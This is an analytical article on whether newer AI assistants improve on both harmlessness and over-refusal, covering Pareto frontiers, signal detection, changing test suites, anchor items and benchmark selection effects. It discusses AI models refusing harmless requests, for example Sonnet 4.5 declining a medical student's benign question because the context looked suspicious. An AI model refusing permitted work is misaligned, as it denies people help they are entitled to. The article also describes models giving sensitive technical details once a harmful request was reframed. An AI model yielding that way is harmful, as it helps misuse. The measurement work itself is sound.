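# Are newer AI assistants both more helpful and less harmful? Comparability problems in measurements across model generations

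## What a comparison between model generations measures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that answer requests in ordinary language. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. An assistant can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Training that reduces one of these errors often increases the other.

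Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting the results of their safety and capability tests. Two of its figures concern refusals. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model responds to without assisting the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model declines. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, and lists refusals of harmless requests separately. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high harmless response rates together with over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI has used the phrase "Pareto improvement" for its GPT-6 Astra model.

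Anyone who uses such figures to buy, regulate or study a model wants to know whether the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness has eased or the developer has only chosen a different balance between them.

### Operating points and frontiers

Neither rate means much alone. A model that refuses every prompt is perfectly harmless but useless, as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pointed out, and a model that complies with every prompt never over-refuses. Comparisons should therefore use each model's operating point, the pair of rates it shows under one set of settings. A Pareto improvement makes at least one of the two rates better and neither worse. The frontier consists of the operating points at which no available alternative does better on one rate without doing worse on the other.

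*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) drew a frontier for 21 models with downloadable weights. Qwen-2.5-7B declined 0.80% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Llama-3-8B is off the frontier because it did worse on both measures, at 11.12% and 0.30%. DeepSeek-R1-7B is on the frontier because it declined only 0.26% of the benign prompts, the lowest share in the audit. But it gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones, a rate few companies would accept in a product, so being on the frontier is weak evidence that a model is good overall.

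The term "available alternative" is also ambiguous. Al Hasan and Biswas compared different models, each at a single operating point. But each model also has its own frontier, which consists of the best points it can reach under different instructions and settings. A claim about a new generation could refer to the frontier across models or to the frontier of a single model.

### Where the measurements come from

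Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built assistants at Anthropic from two separate collections of human judgements. Paid raters talked with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The researchers then trained preference models to predict these choices and used the predictions as the reward for training the assistants. A preference model trained on only one collection did much worse than chance on the other.

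That is a very direct sign that the two aims conflict. Larger preference models were less affected, though. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. So there was some reason from the start to think that the trade-off could ease.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) plotted harmlessness against helpfulness at successive stages of training, which gave "a rough outline of a pareto frontier for each model". Assistants that learned harmlessness from an AI's feedback, based on a short list of written principles, were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants that learned it from human raters. The axes showed Elo scores, a chess rating method used here to summarise how often raters preferred one model's responses to another's.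 Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, and they depend on what the raters are looking for. This time raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the researchers believed this was why the purely helpful models scored much closer in harmlessness to the helpful-and-harmless ones than before.

Today's system cards report refusal rates instead of the human preference scores shown in those plots. A refusal rate depends on the prompts used just as heavily as an Elo score does, although it looks more absolute. Many of those prompts come from two public tests or are modeled on them.

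XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Some use homonyms or figures of speech ("kill time"), and others ask about violence in video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues then made small edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe contrasts, so that "kill a Python process" becomes a question about killing a person. They included the contrasts to catch models that comply with everything, not as a full test of safety.

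Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated about 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories for *OR-Bench*. They had one language model write toxic requests and rewrite each into five borderline but harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and another 600 toxic prompts test whether models refuse harmful requests. Versions of *OR-Bench* differ greatly in size, and the one documented on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page has 150 prompts of each kind.

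### Moving along a trade-off, or moving the trade-off

A new model can score differently from the old one because its developer has traded some helpfulness for harmlessness, or the reverse. XSTest showed that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) can cause such a shift within a single model. Without a system prompt, Mistral's 7B model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a guardrail prompt reduced the unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%.

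Releases of the same product can also differ in this way. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the first 2023 release of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4% of safe prompts and the 2024 release refused 12.7%. But the 2024 release also rejected only 62% of the toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the improvement had come with a loss of safety. Training for safety and helpfulness together does not necessarily avoid this tradeoff. In the agent experiments of *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), such training produced another point on the same line, along which safety falls as helpfulness rises.

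Dominance is a stronger result. One operating point dominates another when it is better on at least one rate and no worse on the other. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B's point dominates Llama-3-8B's. A "Pareto improvement" strictly requires only dominance, which compares just those two points.

If the whole frontier moved outward, the newer model would do better at every level of caution a user might choose. But the two models' frontiers can cross, so the newer model could be better for a children's education service, which will accept many needless refusals, and worse for security researchers, who will accept hardly any. Measuring a single pair of rates for each model is not enough to rule this out.

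### Separating caution from discrimination

Signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions under uncertainty, gives a way to tell a more cautious model from a more discerning one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies it to refusals, counting the refusal of a harmful request as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm.

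Imagine that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmless requests form a bell curve at the low end of the scale, harmful requests form another further up, and the model refuses whatever falls above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, c. With H for the share of harmful requests refused, F for the share of harmless requests refused, and z for the function that turns a share into a number of standard deviations:

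d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Take an older model that refuses 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests. Since only 5% of harmless requests lie above its threshold, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their centre. Since 95% of harmful requests lie above it, it must also be 1.645 below theirs. The centres are therefore 3.29 apart. Now compare two possible successors:

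| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| More cautious successor | 97% | 8% | 3.29 | −0.24 |
| More discerning successor | 97% | 3% | 3.76 | 0.00 |

The cautious successor separates harmful from harmless requests no better than the older model did. Its refusal threshold is about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, and the same shift would have given the older model almost exactly the same refusal rates. The older model could not have matched the discerning successor by moving its threshold, because it would have refused about 8% of harmless requests if it were set to refuse 97% of harmful ones.

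By the same arithmetic, a lower refusal threshold could produce a gain in a system card with only a small rise in over-refusal. The harmless response rate rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. If we treat these as refusal rates and assume, for illustration, that Opus 4 declined 1% of harmless requests, then lowering the threshold enough to produce the whole gain would raise over-refusal to about 2.3%. From a starting rate of 0.1%, over-refusal would rise to only about 0.3%, and a benign test set of a few hundred prompts could easily miss a change that small.

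Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran 13 models on the same requests under eight families of system prompt. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, with the average criterion falling from 0.553 to 0.302. The prompts changed d′ much less, and in different directions for different models, whereas d′ differed greatly between models. The evidence for the three proprietary models is limited, since each model's results are based on 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

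Both patterns also appear between generations. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports d′ and c for a different decision, whether a model working with software tools should carry out a task or stop, for example because a detail is missing or a tool has failed. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the threshold moved clearly towards acting. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, although the uncertainty intervals just overlap. Few of these tasks involve harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about refusals, but they show that a new release can change the threshold and not much else.

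### What one pair of rates leaves open

The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, moving the threshold alone changes d′. Suppose the curve for harmful requests is one and a half times as wide as the curve for harmless ones, and a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises until the model refuses only 1% of harmless requests, it will refuse about 88% of harmful ones. The formula then gives a d′ of 3.52 instead of 3.29, although only the threshold has changed. The widths cannot be estimated from one pair of rates, so a small rise in d′ between generations is poor evidence that the newer model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

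A cruder check does not use the bell curves. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts, within each set of requests, how many switch from answered to refused when the condition changes and how many switch the other way. The same counts could be used to compare two model generations. If the newer model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, that would suggest greater caution. Refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones would suggest a real gain.

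Both methods require testing the two models on the same requests, because harder requests bring the two curves closer together and lower d′ for any model. Estimates of the criterion are also hard to compare across benchmarks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that estimates from yes-or-no labels depend on each benchmark's mix of examples. Finally, the theory treats refusal as a yes-or-no decision. A safe completion, which gives the permissible part of an answer, counts as a success in the harmless response rate but not as a refusal, so putting a system card's figures into the formula gives only an approximation.

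The older model may have been tested under settings that left it well short of the best tradeoff between helpfulness and harm it could have reached. Liu and colleagues found a clear case when they added instructions about restraint to DeepSeek V4 Pro's system prompt. With one mild sentence that allowed it to ask or decline, the model stopped on 58.4% of the tasks where it should have stopped and on 14.5% of those where it should have gone ahead. With a stricter and more detailed instruction, the same model did better on both counts, at 67.0% and 9.5%. If the mild version had been last year's release and the strict version this year's, the comparison would have looked like a Pareto improvement. The researchers wrote the strict instruction with full knowledge of the test's categories, so an ordinary deployer would probably gain less. Still, a new model that beats its predecessor's published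 result may not beat the best result the predecessor could have achieved, and the only way to find out is to run the older model under a range of settings.

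## Checking whether both models took the same test

Developers revise their test suites (the prompts, languages, categories and scoring rules used in an evaluation) between releases, often for good reasons. New kinds of misuse appear, and older prompts become saturated, meaning that nearly all models score close to the maximum. But after a revision, anyone who compares a figure from last year's system card with one from this year's is comparing two models on two different tests.

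### One model, two over-refusal rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that the model refused 0.68% of the benign requests in a revised test suite, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.83%. On the same test, then, over-refusal fell by almost a fifth. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, published the previous November, reports a rate of 0.23% for that model on the earlier version of the suite. Comparing this rate with the 0.68% for Opus 4.6 would make over-refusal appear to have tripled, because the two rates come from different tests.

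Anthropic had since started running all prompts in Hindi as well as the six earlier languages, and had added a category on high-yield explosives. Hindi accounts for little of the jump, since Opus 4.5's average in the February card is 0.83% with Hindi and 0.72% without it. That leaves about half a percentage point for the explosives prompts and anything else that changed. If explosives, as one of 15 topics, made up a fifteenth of the prompts and nothing else had changed, Opus 4.5 would have had to refuse about 7.6% of the harmless questions about explosives to account for that half point. This is plausible, since Anthropic mentions that Opus 4.6 was more cautious about explosives than about other topics, but the card doesn't list rates by topic.

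The increase also varied widely by language. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0.17% to 0.22% in English, from 0.17% to 0.92% in Korean, and from 0.32% to 1.35% in Arabic. The prompts are translations of one another, so either Opus 4.5 was far more cautious about explosives in Arabic than in English, or something else in the suite changed too.

Even the fall in over-refusal from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on the mix of languages tested. The rate fell in six of the seven languages but rose in English, from 0.22% to 0.37%. Anthropic calls the trend consistent across all tested languages, but its own English figures contradict this. An English-only suite, the kind Anthropic used as recently as August 2025, would have shown a rise.

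### The Claude series, suite by suite

The table below extends the comparison to other Claude models. The first column comes from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, and the May column from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The last column combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and its later card for Claude Fable 5.1. These three cards report almost identical figures for older models, so their results appear to come from the same test suite.

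Each cell gives the harmless response rate first and the over-refusal rate second. Cells in the same column use the same test suite, so they can be compared. Cells in the same row show one model's results on different tests.

| Model | Aug 2025: English only | Nov 2025: six languages | Feb 2026: Hindi and explosives added | May 2026: new grader | June 2026 onwards: further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
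| Opus 4 | 97.27% / 0.05% | | | | |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% / 0.08% | 99.14% / 0.13% | | | |
| Sonnet 4.5 | | 98.87% / 0.05% | 97.95% / 0.09% | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | | 99.31% / 0.10% | 98.70% / 0.26% | | |
| Opus 4.5 | | 99.78% / 0.23% | 99.69% / 0.83% | | |
| Opus 4.6 | | | 99.64% / 0.68% | | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | | | | 98.18% / 0.40% | 97.71% / 0.40% |
| Mythos Preview | | | | 97.23% / 0.05% | 95.86% / 0.01% |
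| Opus 4.7 | | | | 97.43% / 0.31% | |
| Opus 4.8 | | | | 97.98% / 0.36% | 97.46% / 0.35% |
| Mythos 5 | | | | | 97.09% / 0.03% |
| Fable 5 | | | | | 96.94% / 0.01% |
| Sonnet 5 | | | | | 96.65% / 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | | | | | 96.34% / 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | | | | | 94.67% / 0% |

From May 2026, the figures are for models without a system prompt, and a system prompt can change both rates. Anthropic's margins of error for the harmless response rate are mostly about 0.2 points or less, but they reach 0.43 in the August column and 0.73 for Fable 5.1.

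A change of test suite can make a model appear to improve. Opus 4.1's harmless response rate rose from 98.76% in August to 99.14% in November, but the English column of the November card still shows 98.76%. The whole gain therefore came from adding five languages in which the model did better on average. Comparing Opus 4.1's August figure with Opus 4.5's November figure gives a gain of 1.02 points, but the gain is only 0.64 points when both models are measured on the November suite. More than a third of the apparent progress came from the added languages.

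A change to the test can also hide progress. In May, Opus 4.8 scored 0.55 points better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests. A month later, Opus 4.8's score was 0.52 points lower, which Anthropic attributed to "routine evaluation updates". Comparing Opus 4.8's June score with Opus 4.7's May score therefore shows almost no improvement.

Over the whole period, the newest models look much worse than the older ones. Opus 4.5 failed to give a harmless response to 0.22% of harmful requests in November 2025, and Opus 5 failed on 3.66% in July 2026, nearly 17 times the rate. The table cannot show how much of this increase is real, because none of the four models in the February column appears in the May column, and in between Anthropic switched to a grader (the language model that scores the responses) that catches more moderate violations. Opus 5 may assist with more harmful requests than Opus 4.5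 did, or the test may have become strict enough to account for the difference.

Comparisons within the last column are much safer. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, over-refusal fell from 0.35% to 0.09%, but the harmless response rate also fell, from 97.46% to 96.34%, so neither model is better on both measures.

### Conversations that change by themselves

Tests with longer conversations are even harder to hold constant. Anthropic's policy experts write a specification of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then writes that user's messages. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as the simulated user. The attempts to escalate became noticeably more detailed and persuasive, so the test became harder even where the specifications stayed the same.

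The results are also much noisier. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 54% of the time in May and 70% in June, with margins of error of 14 and 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced all its conversations about influence operations with 16 new scenarios and a rule that counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, so older scores on that topic can't be used to judge the new model.

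### OpenAI's replacement of its suite

OpenAI switched from one test set, the Standard evaluations, to another, the Production Benchmarks, which is a bigger change than adding a language or a category. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with newer ones. This warning is clearer than Anthropic's. When Anthropic changed its grader, for instance, it said only that older models' scores might differ "slightly" from those in earlier cards.

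Anyone following the GPT models should compare only scores from the same card and the same benchmark. A higher or lower score after the switch does not mean that the newer model is more or less safe. A purchaser with a fixed requirement, such as a minimum score in a contract, has to name the suite as well as the number.

### Running the older model again

The simplest fix is to run the older model on the new suite and print both results together. Anthropic's cards do this, which is the only reason anyone can tell that over-refusal fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It should also be inexpensive, since the standard suite in the February card is built on about 6,000 handwritten prompts.

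The older model has to be available, though. Anthropic revised its conversations about tracking and surveillance for the Sonnet 5 card after it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US government export control directive, so the new test has no results for either. Retiring a model also leaves it without results on later tests, and outsiders cannot run those tests on it unless its weights are public.

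Re-running also doesn't show how large the difference would be on another suite. Opus 4.5 refused more benign prompts than Haiku 4.5 did, by 0.13 percentage points on the November suite and 0.57 on the February suite. Its lead over Sonnet 4.5 in harmless responses almost doubled between the two suites, from 0.91 to 1.74 points. Each comparison is fair, but it holds for one mix of prompts, including the weight given to each category.

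For the same reason, differences from successive cards cannot be added up to give a long-run trend. Over-refusal rose by 0.03 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 and by 0.10 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, then fell by 0.15 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The sum is a fall of 0.02 points, which would suggest that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about as rarely as Opus 4. But the fall of 0.15 comes from a suite on which Opus 4.5 refused more than three times as often as on the November suite. Scaled down in proportion, that fall would be about 0.04 points, and the sum would be a rise of 0.09. The two sums are in opposite directions, and neither is reliable.

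### Publishing both suites for one release

A developer can do better by running both models on both suites when it makes the change. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the two cards supply three of the four over-refusal rates:

| Model | November suite | February suite |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | not given | 0.68% |

Without the missing figure, we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 improved on the older prompts. If it improved there by the same proportion, it would have refused about 0.19% of the November suite. If it had refused 0.30%, it would have been worse on the older prompts, and the whole improvement would have come from what Anthropic added in February. The rise in English makes this a real possibility.

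Publishing results from both suites once links the old series to the new one at a single point. This works less well when the old suite is saturated, which is often why the developer is replacing it. Two models that refuse almost none of the old benign prompts will score about the same on them, however much they differ on the new ones. The old suite can still reveal a large regression, and Anthropic says this is why it still runs its nearly saturated tests. Side-by-side results also help only if the new suite stays in use. In February Anthropic published results for a harder experimental set next to the standard one, but by May it had retired the harder set.

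### Linking through anchor items

Examination boards also have to compare candidates who took different exams. They cannot set the same exam every year because the questions get out, so they often carry some questions over unchanged. They use these anchor items to measure how the two groups of candidates differ, then work out how much of the remaining difference in scores comes from the difficulty of the exams. Testing specialists call this linking, or equating in its strictest form, when scores on the two exams become interchangeable.

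The same method can be applied to refusals. Suppose that a developer replaces 3,000 of the 5,000 benign prompts in its suite and keeps the other 2,000 as anchors. The older model is no longer available, so it has only taken the old suite. The invented results are:

| Benign prompts refused | Older model, old suite | Newer model, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%) |
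| Anchor items only | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 18 of 2,000 (0.9%) |

Over-refusal rose by half in the headline figures but fell by 40% on the anchors, where both models faced identical prompts. The newer model's refusal rate on the whole new suite is 3.0 ÷ 0.9 = 3.33 times its rate on the anchors. If the same ratio holds for the older model, it would have refused 1.5% × 3.33 = 5.0% of the new suite. On this linked comparison, over-refusal fell from an estimated 5.0% to 3.0%.

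The estimate is much less precise than it looks because it is based on only 30 refusals by one model and 18 by the other. Chance alone could put the older model's linked rate anywhere from about 3% to 9%. So even with 2,000 anchors, the data do not quite rule out the possibility that nothing improved. Over-refusal rates in recent system cards are usually well below 1%, and measuring rates that low requires a large anchor set.

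The calculation also assumes that the new prompts are harder by the same amount for both models. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this assumption because several Claude models were tested on two successive suites, so the suites can be linked by shared models instead of shared prompts.

Between May and June 2026, the assumption fit Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 well. The share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response rose from 2.02% to 2.54% for Opus 4.8 and from 1.82% to 2.29% for Sonnet 4.6, an increase of about 26% in each case. Opus 4.7 has no figure on the later suite, but applying the same increase gives an estimated harmless response rate of about 96.8%, roughly half a percentage point above Opus 5. Mythos Preview's share rose more, by about half. However, its June figure covers only its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, while the May card describes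 its rates as averages with and without thinking. This change in what was measured may explain part of the larger increase.

The assumption that all models' rates change in the same proportion failed between November 2025 and February 2026. Over-refusal rose from 0.05% to 0.09% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.10% to 0.26% for Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic had already retired Opus 4.5 and re-run only these two smaller models, scaling up Opus 4.5's November rate in the same proportion would have given 0.41% based on Sonnet 4.5, or 0.60% based on Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6, at 0.68%, would have seemed to over-refuse more than its predecessor on either estimate. In the actual re-run, Opus 4.5's rate was 0.83%, so Opus 4.6 over-refused less.

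The likely reason is that the new material affected Opus 4.5 more than it did the smaller models. Linking can correct for a test that has become harder for all the models, but not for a new topic or language that one model treats with special caution.

### How anchors fail

Anchors also stop working if they leak into training data, because a model trained on them may answer them well without having improved on anything else. In the invented example, suppose the leak cuts the newer model's refusals on the anchors from 18 to 6, while it still refuses 132 of the 3,000 new prompts. Its refusal rate on the whole new suite is then 2.8%, and the link puts the older model's at 13.8%. The improvement appears to be 80%, rather than the 40% measured with clean anchors, because the leak makes the new prompts seem much harder than they are and so inflates the older model's estimated rate.

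Public tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench are convenient anchors for comparing model generations because anyone can run the same version on any model. But their prompts have been online for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. A developer can keep its anchors private instead, and readers then have to trust that it left them unchanged.

Saturation has the opposite effect and can hide a real improvement. If the anchors are so easy that each model refuses 2 of the 2,000, we would treat the models as equally cautious and attribute any remaining difference to the difficulty of the new prompts. If one model refuses two and the other refuses one, a single response doubles or halves the estimate. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of the benign prompts, so a ratio with its refusal rate as the denominator is undefined. Anthropic wrote that both the harmful and the benign requests in Opus 4.5's tests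 were nearing saturation even with the added languages, so the prompts with the longest history were already poor anchors.

Anchors should also be representative of the whole suite. If only the English prompts had been kept from November to February, they would not have captured most of the increase in Opus 4.5's over-refusal, which was 0.05 points in English and 0.60 overall. The scoring has to stay fixed as well. When a developer changes its grader, it can keep the results comparable by having the new grader score the older model's stored responses, even if that model is no longer available.

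All this conflicts with keeping a test current. Anthropic says its policy experts keep refreshing the standard prompts to reflect new threats and real usage, which it considers a better way to keep the test informative than the harder set it retired. Refreshing may be better for finding new weaknesses, but each refreshed prompt leaves one fewer anchor for comparing models. Apart from the English column of November 2025, none of these cards gives separate results for prompts carried over from the previous card.

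## Checking how hard the prompts are and how they were chosen

Even when two models are tested on the same prompts, the result depends on which prompts were chosen. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to more of the harmful requests in one set of prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it also refused more of the harmless requests. On another set, it did better than Sonnet 4.5 on both measures.

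### How saturation hides differences

A prompt that every model handles correctly can't tell us which model is better, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, shows how quickly a prompt loses its value as models move away from its level of difficulty. It puts the probability of a correct response at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the prompt's difficulty. Suppose a new model's ability is one unit higher than its predecessor's. On a prompt that the predecessor got right half the time, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%. On a prompt that it got right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds only 0.6 points. On one that it got right 1% of the time, it adds 1.7.

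On AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the Stanford lab applies this formula to the results of 81 models on 400 harmful requests and marks the test as saturated. The models received these requests directly, without the 16 attack methods used in the original test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same idea to describe how tests age. It models a test item as separating the best AI models most sharply when its difficulty matches their ability, so as models improve, the useful information increasingly comes from the hardest items.

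Anthropic's baseline set of benign prompts is nearly saturated, since Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.09% of them. A later model could lower that rate by at most 0.09 percentage points but could easily raise it. Any gain would have to show up almost entirely on the harmful requests, and even a little extra caution would make the comparison look like a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Two sets of prompts, two opposite results

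Anthropic built the baseline set from about 6,000 handwritten prompts. The harmful ones clearly violate its usage policy, and the benign ones are plainly harmless questions on sensitive topics. Because recent models scored almost perfectly on both, Anthropic also tried a harder, experimental set. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, and altered their style.

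The harmful requests became less explicit. In one example about trafficking, the new version leaves out the stated purpose and asks about contacting young people leaving foster care. The benign requests gained elaborate justifications or an academic setting. For instance, a question about how researchers measure unconscious bias now comes from a psychology student writing a literature review for a thesis.

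| Model | Baseline: harmless responses | Baseline: over-refusal | Harder set: harmless responses | Harder set: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 0.09% | 98.40% | 8.50% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 0.68% | 99.18% | 0.04% |

On the baseline set, Opus 4.6 gained 1.69 points on harmful requests, but its over-refusal rate was more than seven times as high, which is a trade-off. On the harder set, it gained 0.78 points on harmful requests and almost never refused a harmless one, which is a Pareto improvement.

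The contrast is larger in d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. If we treat the harmless response rate as a refusal rate, d′ on the baseline set is about 5.2 for both models, and only their threshold for refusing differs. On the harder set, d′ is about 3.5 for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.8 for Opus 4.6. These values are rough, because rates this close to 0% or 100% depend on the far tails of the bell curves. Still, the baseline results alone would suggest that Opus 4.6 is only more cautious than Sonnet 4.5, while the harder set alone would suggest that it is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

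### Could something else explain the reversal?

The two sets differ in language as well as difficulty, because Anthropic ran the baseline prompts in seven languages and the harder ones only in English. The baseline results in English alone still show a trade-off. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to more of the harmful requests than Sonnet 4.5 (99.11% against 98.60%), but it also refused more of the benign ones (0.37% against 0.04%).

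The harder set also left out high-yield explosives, a topic on which Opus 4.6 was especially cautious. If explosives made up a fifteenth of the English baseline prompts, refusing about 5% of the harmless questions about them would account for Opus 4.6's whole disadvantage, which is quite possible. However, the same pattern appears in requests about suicide and self-harm, for which Anthropic gives separate results in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card. Opus 4.6 had the better harmless response rate on these requests (99.75% against 98.93%) but the worse over-refusal rate (0.25% against 0.01%). The explosives prompts also can't explain why Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal rate was 0.04% on one set of English prompts and 8.50% on the other.

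A more serious objection is that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 belong to different classes, since Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. However, the results for Sonnet 4.6, the direct successor to Sonnet 4.5, show the same reversal. On the baseline set, the harmless response rate rose from 97.89% for Sonnet 4.5 to 99.38% for Sonnet 4.6, while over-refusal rose from 0.08% to 0.41%. On the harder set, the harmless response rate rose from 98.40% to 99.40%, and over-refusal fell from 8.50% to 0.18%.

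Over-refusal fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on both prompt sets, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the prompts. It was less than a fifth on the baseline set and about 95% on the harder one, where the rate went from 0.83% to 0.04%. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on harmful requests in both sets. That difference was within the margins of error on the baseline set and statistically significant on the harder one, though Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the responses.

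### What the harder set measured

"Harder" turns out to be a misleading label. Here are the over-refusal rates of four Claude models on English prompts:

| Model | Baseline set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

The models' order is reversed, except for the tie between Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was about 200 times as likely to refuse the new prompts as the old ones, while Opus 4.6 was only about a ninth as likely. The Rasch model gives each prompt one difficulty for all AI models, and no choice of difficulties can produce this pattern, so the two sets measure different behaviors.

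Anthropic traced the difference to how the models treat long justifications. In one test prompt, a medical student describes a hospital placement, a supervisor and an upcoming presentation at length, then asks which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined to give diagnostic criteria, partly because the detailed background looked designed to make the request seem legitimate. The question was harmless, and Opus 4.6 answered it.

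Such suspicion makes a model much less helpful to honest users, but it may also stop some dishonest ones. The harder set is poorly suited to testing this. According to Anthropic, the benign prompts gained justifications while the harmful ones became vaguer, so a model that accepted every justification could score very well. A fairer test would attach the same medical student's story to a harmful question.

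There are some signs that the newer models' improvement has a downside. In Anthropic's review of ambiguous requests, Opus 4.6 tended to take technical questions at face value and sometimes gave details before it was clear what the user wanted. Sonnet 4.6 was more willing than Sonnet 4.5 to give technical information when the framing hid the intent, for example when a request about radiological material was presented as emergency planning. In longer conversations about biological weapons, Sonnet 4.6 gave high-level information on reverse genetics once the user had recast the request as general molecular biology, while Sonnet 4.5 refused. Anthropic judged that none of this was detailed enough to enable real harm. But it suggests that part of the improvement from 8.50% came from accepting what users say about themselves more readily, rather than from better judgement.

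Which set matters more depends on who is using the model. Suppose that a share w of a service's harmless but sensitive requests come with elaborate justifications, and that the models refuse these at the rates seen on the harder set and the rest at the English baseline rates. Opus 4.6 then refuses fewer requests overall when

0.37(1 − w) + 0.04w < 0.04(1 − w) + 8.50w

which is true if w is above about 3.8%, or one request in 27. A service for students and researchers probably passes that mark. One whose users mostly type short questions may not, and its users would see more refusals after switching to Opus 4.6.

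### Prompts chosen because an older model failed them

Another way to make a test harder is to collect prompts that existing models have handled badly. OpenAI did this when it replaced its saturated Standard evaluations with the Production Benchmarks. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for that model's August release, the company built the new benchmarks around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". A test built this way leaves room for improvement, but it can also make models appear to improve when they haven't.

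Suppose that an older and a newer model are equally good. Each fails 500 of the same 10,000 prompts, and they have 250 of those failures in common. The developer builds its new test from the 500 prompts that the older model failed.

| Model | Failures on the 500 chosen prompts | Failures on the other 9,500 | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Newer model | 250 | 250 | 500 |

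The older model scores 0% on the new test and the newer one scores 50%, but the test leaves out 250 other prompts that the newer model failed. If the newer model failed 800 of the 10,000 prompts, including the same ones on the test, it would still score 50% and look far better than the older model, even though the older model would be safer. Building the test from the prompts that the newer model failed would reverse the result.

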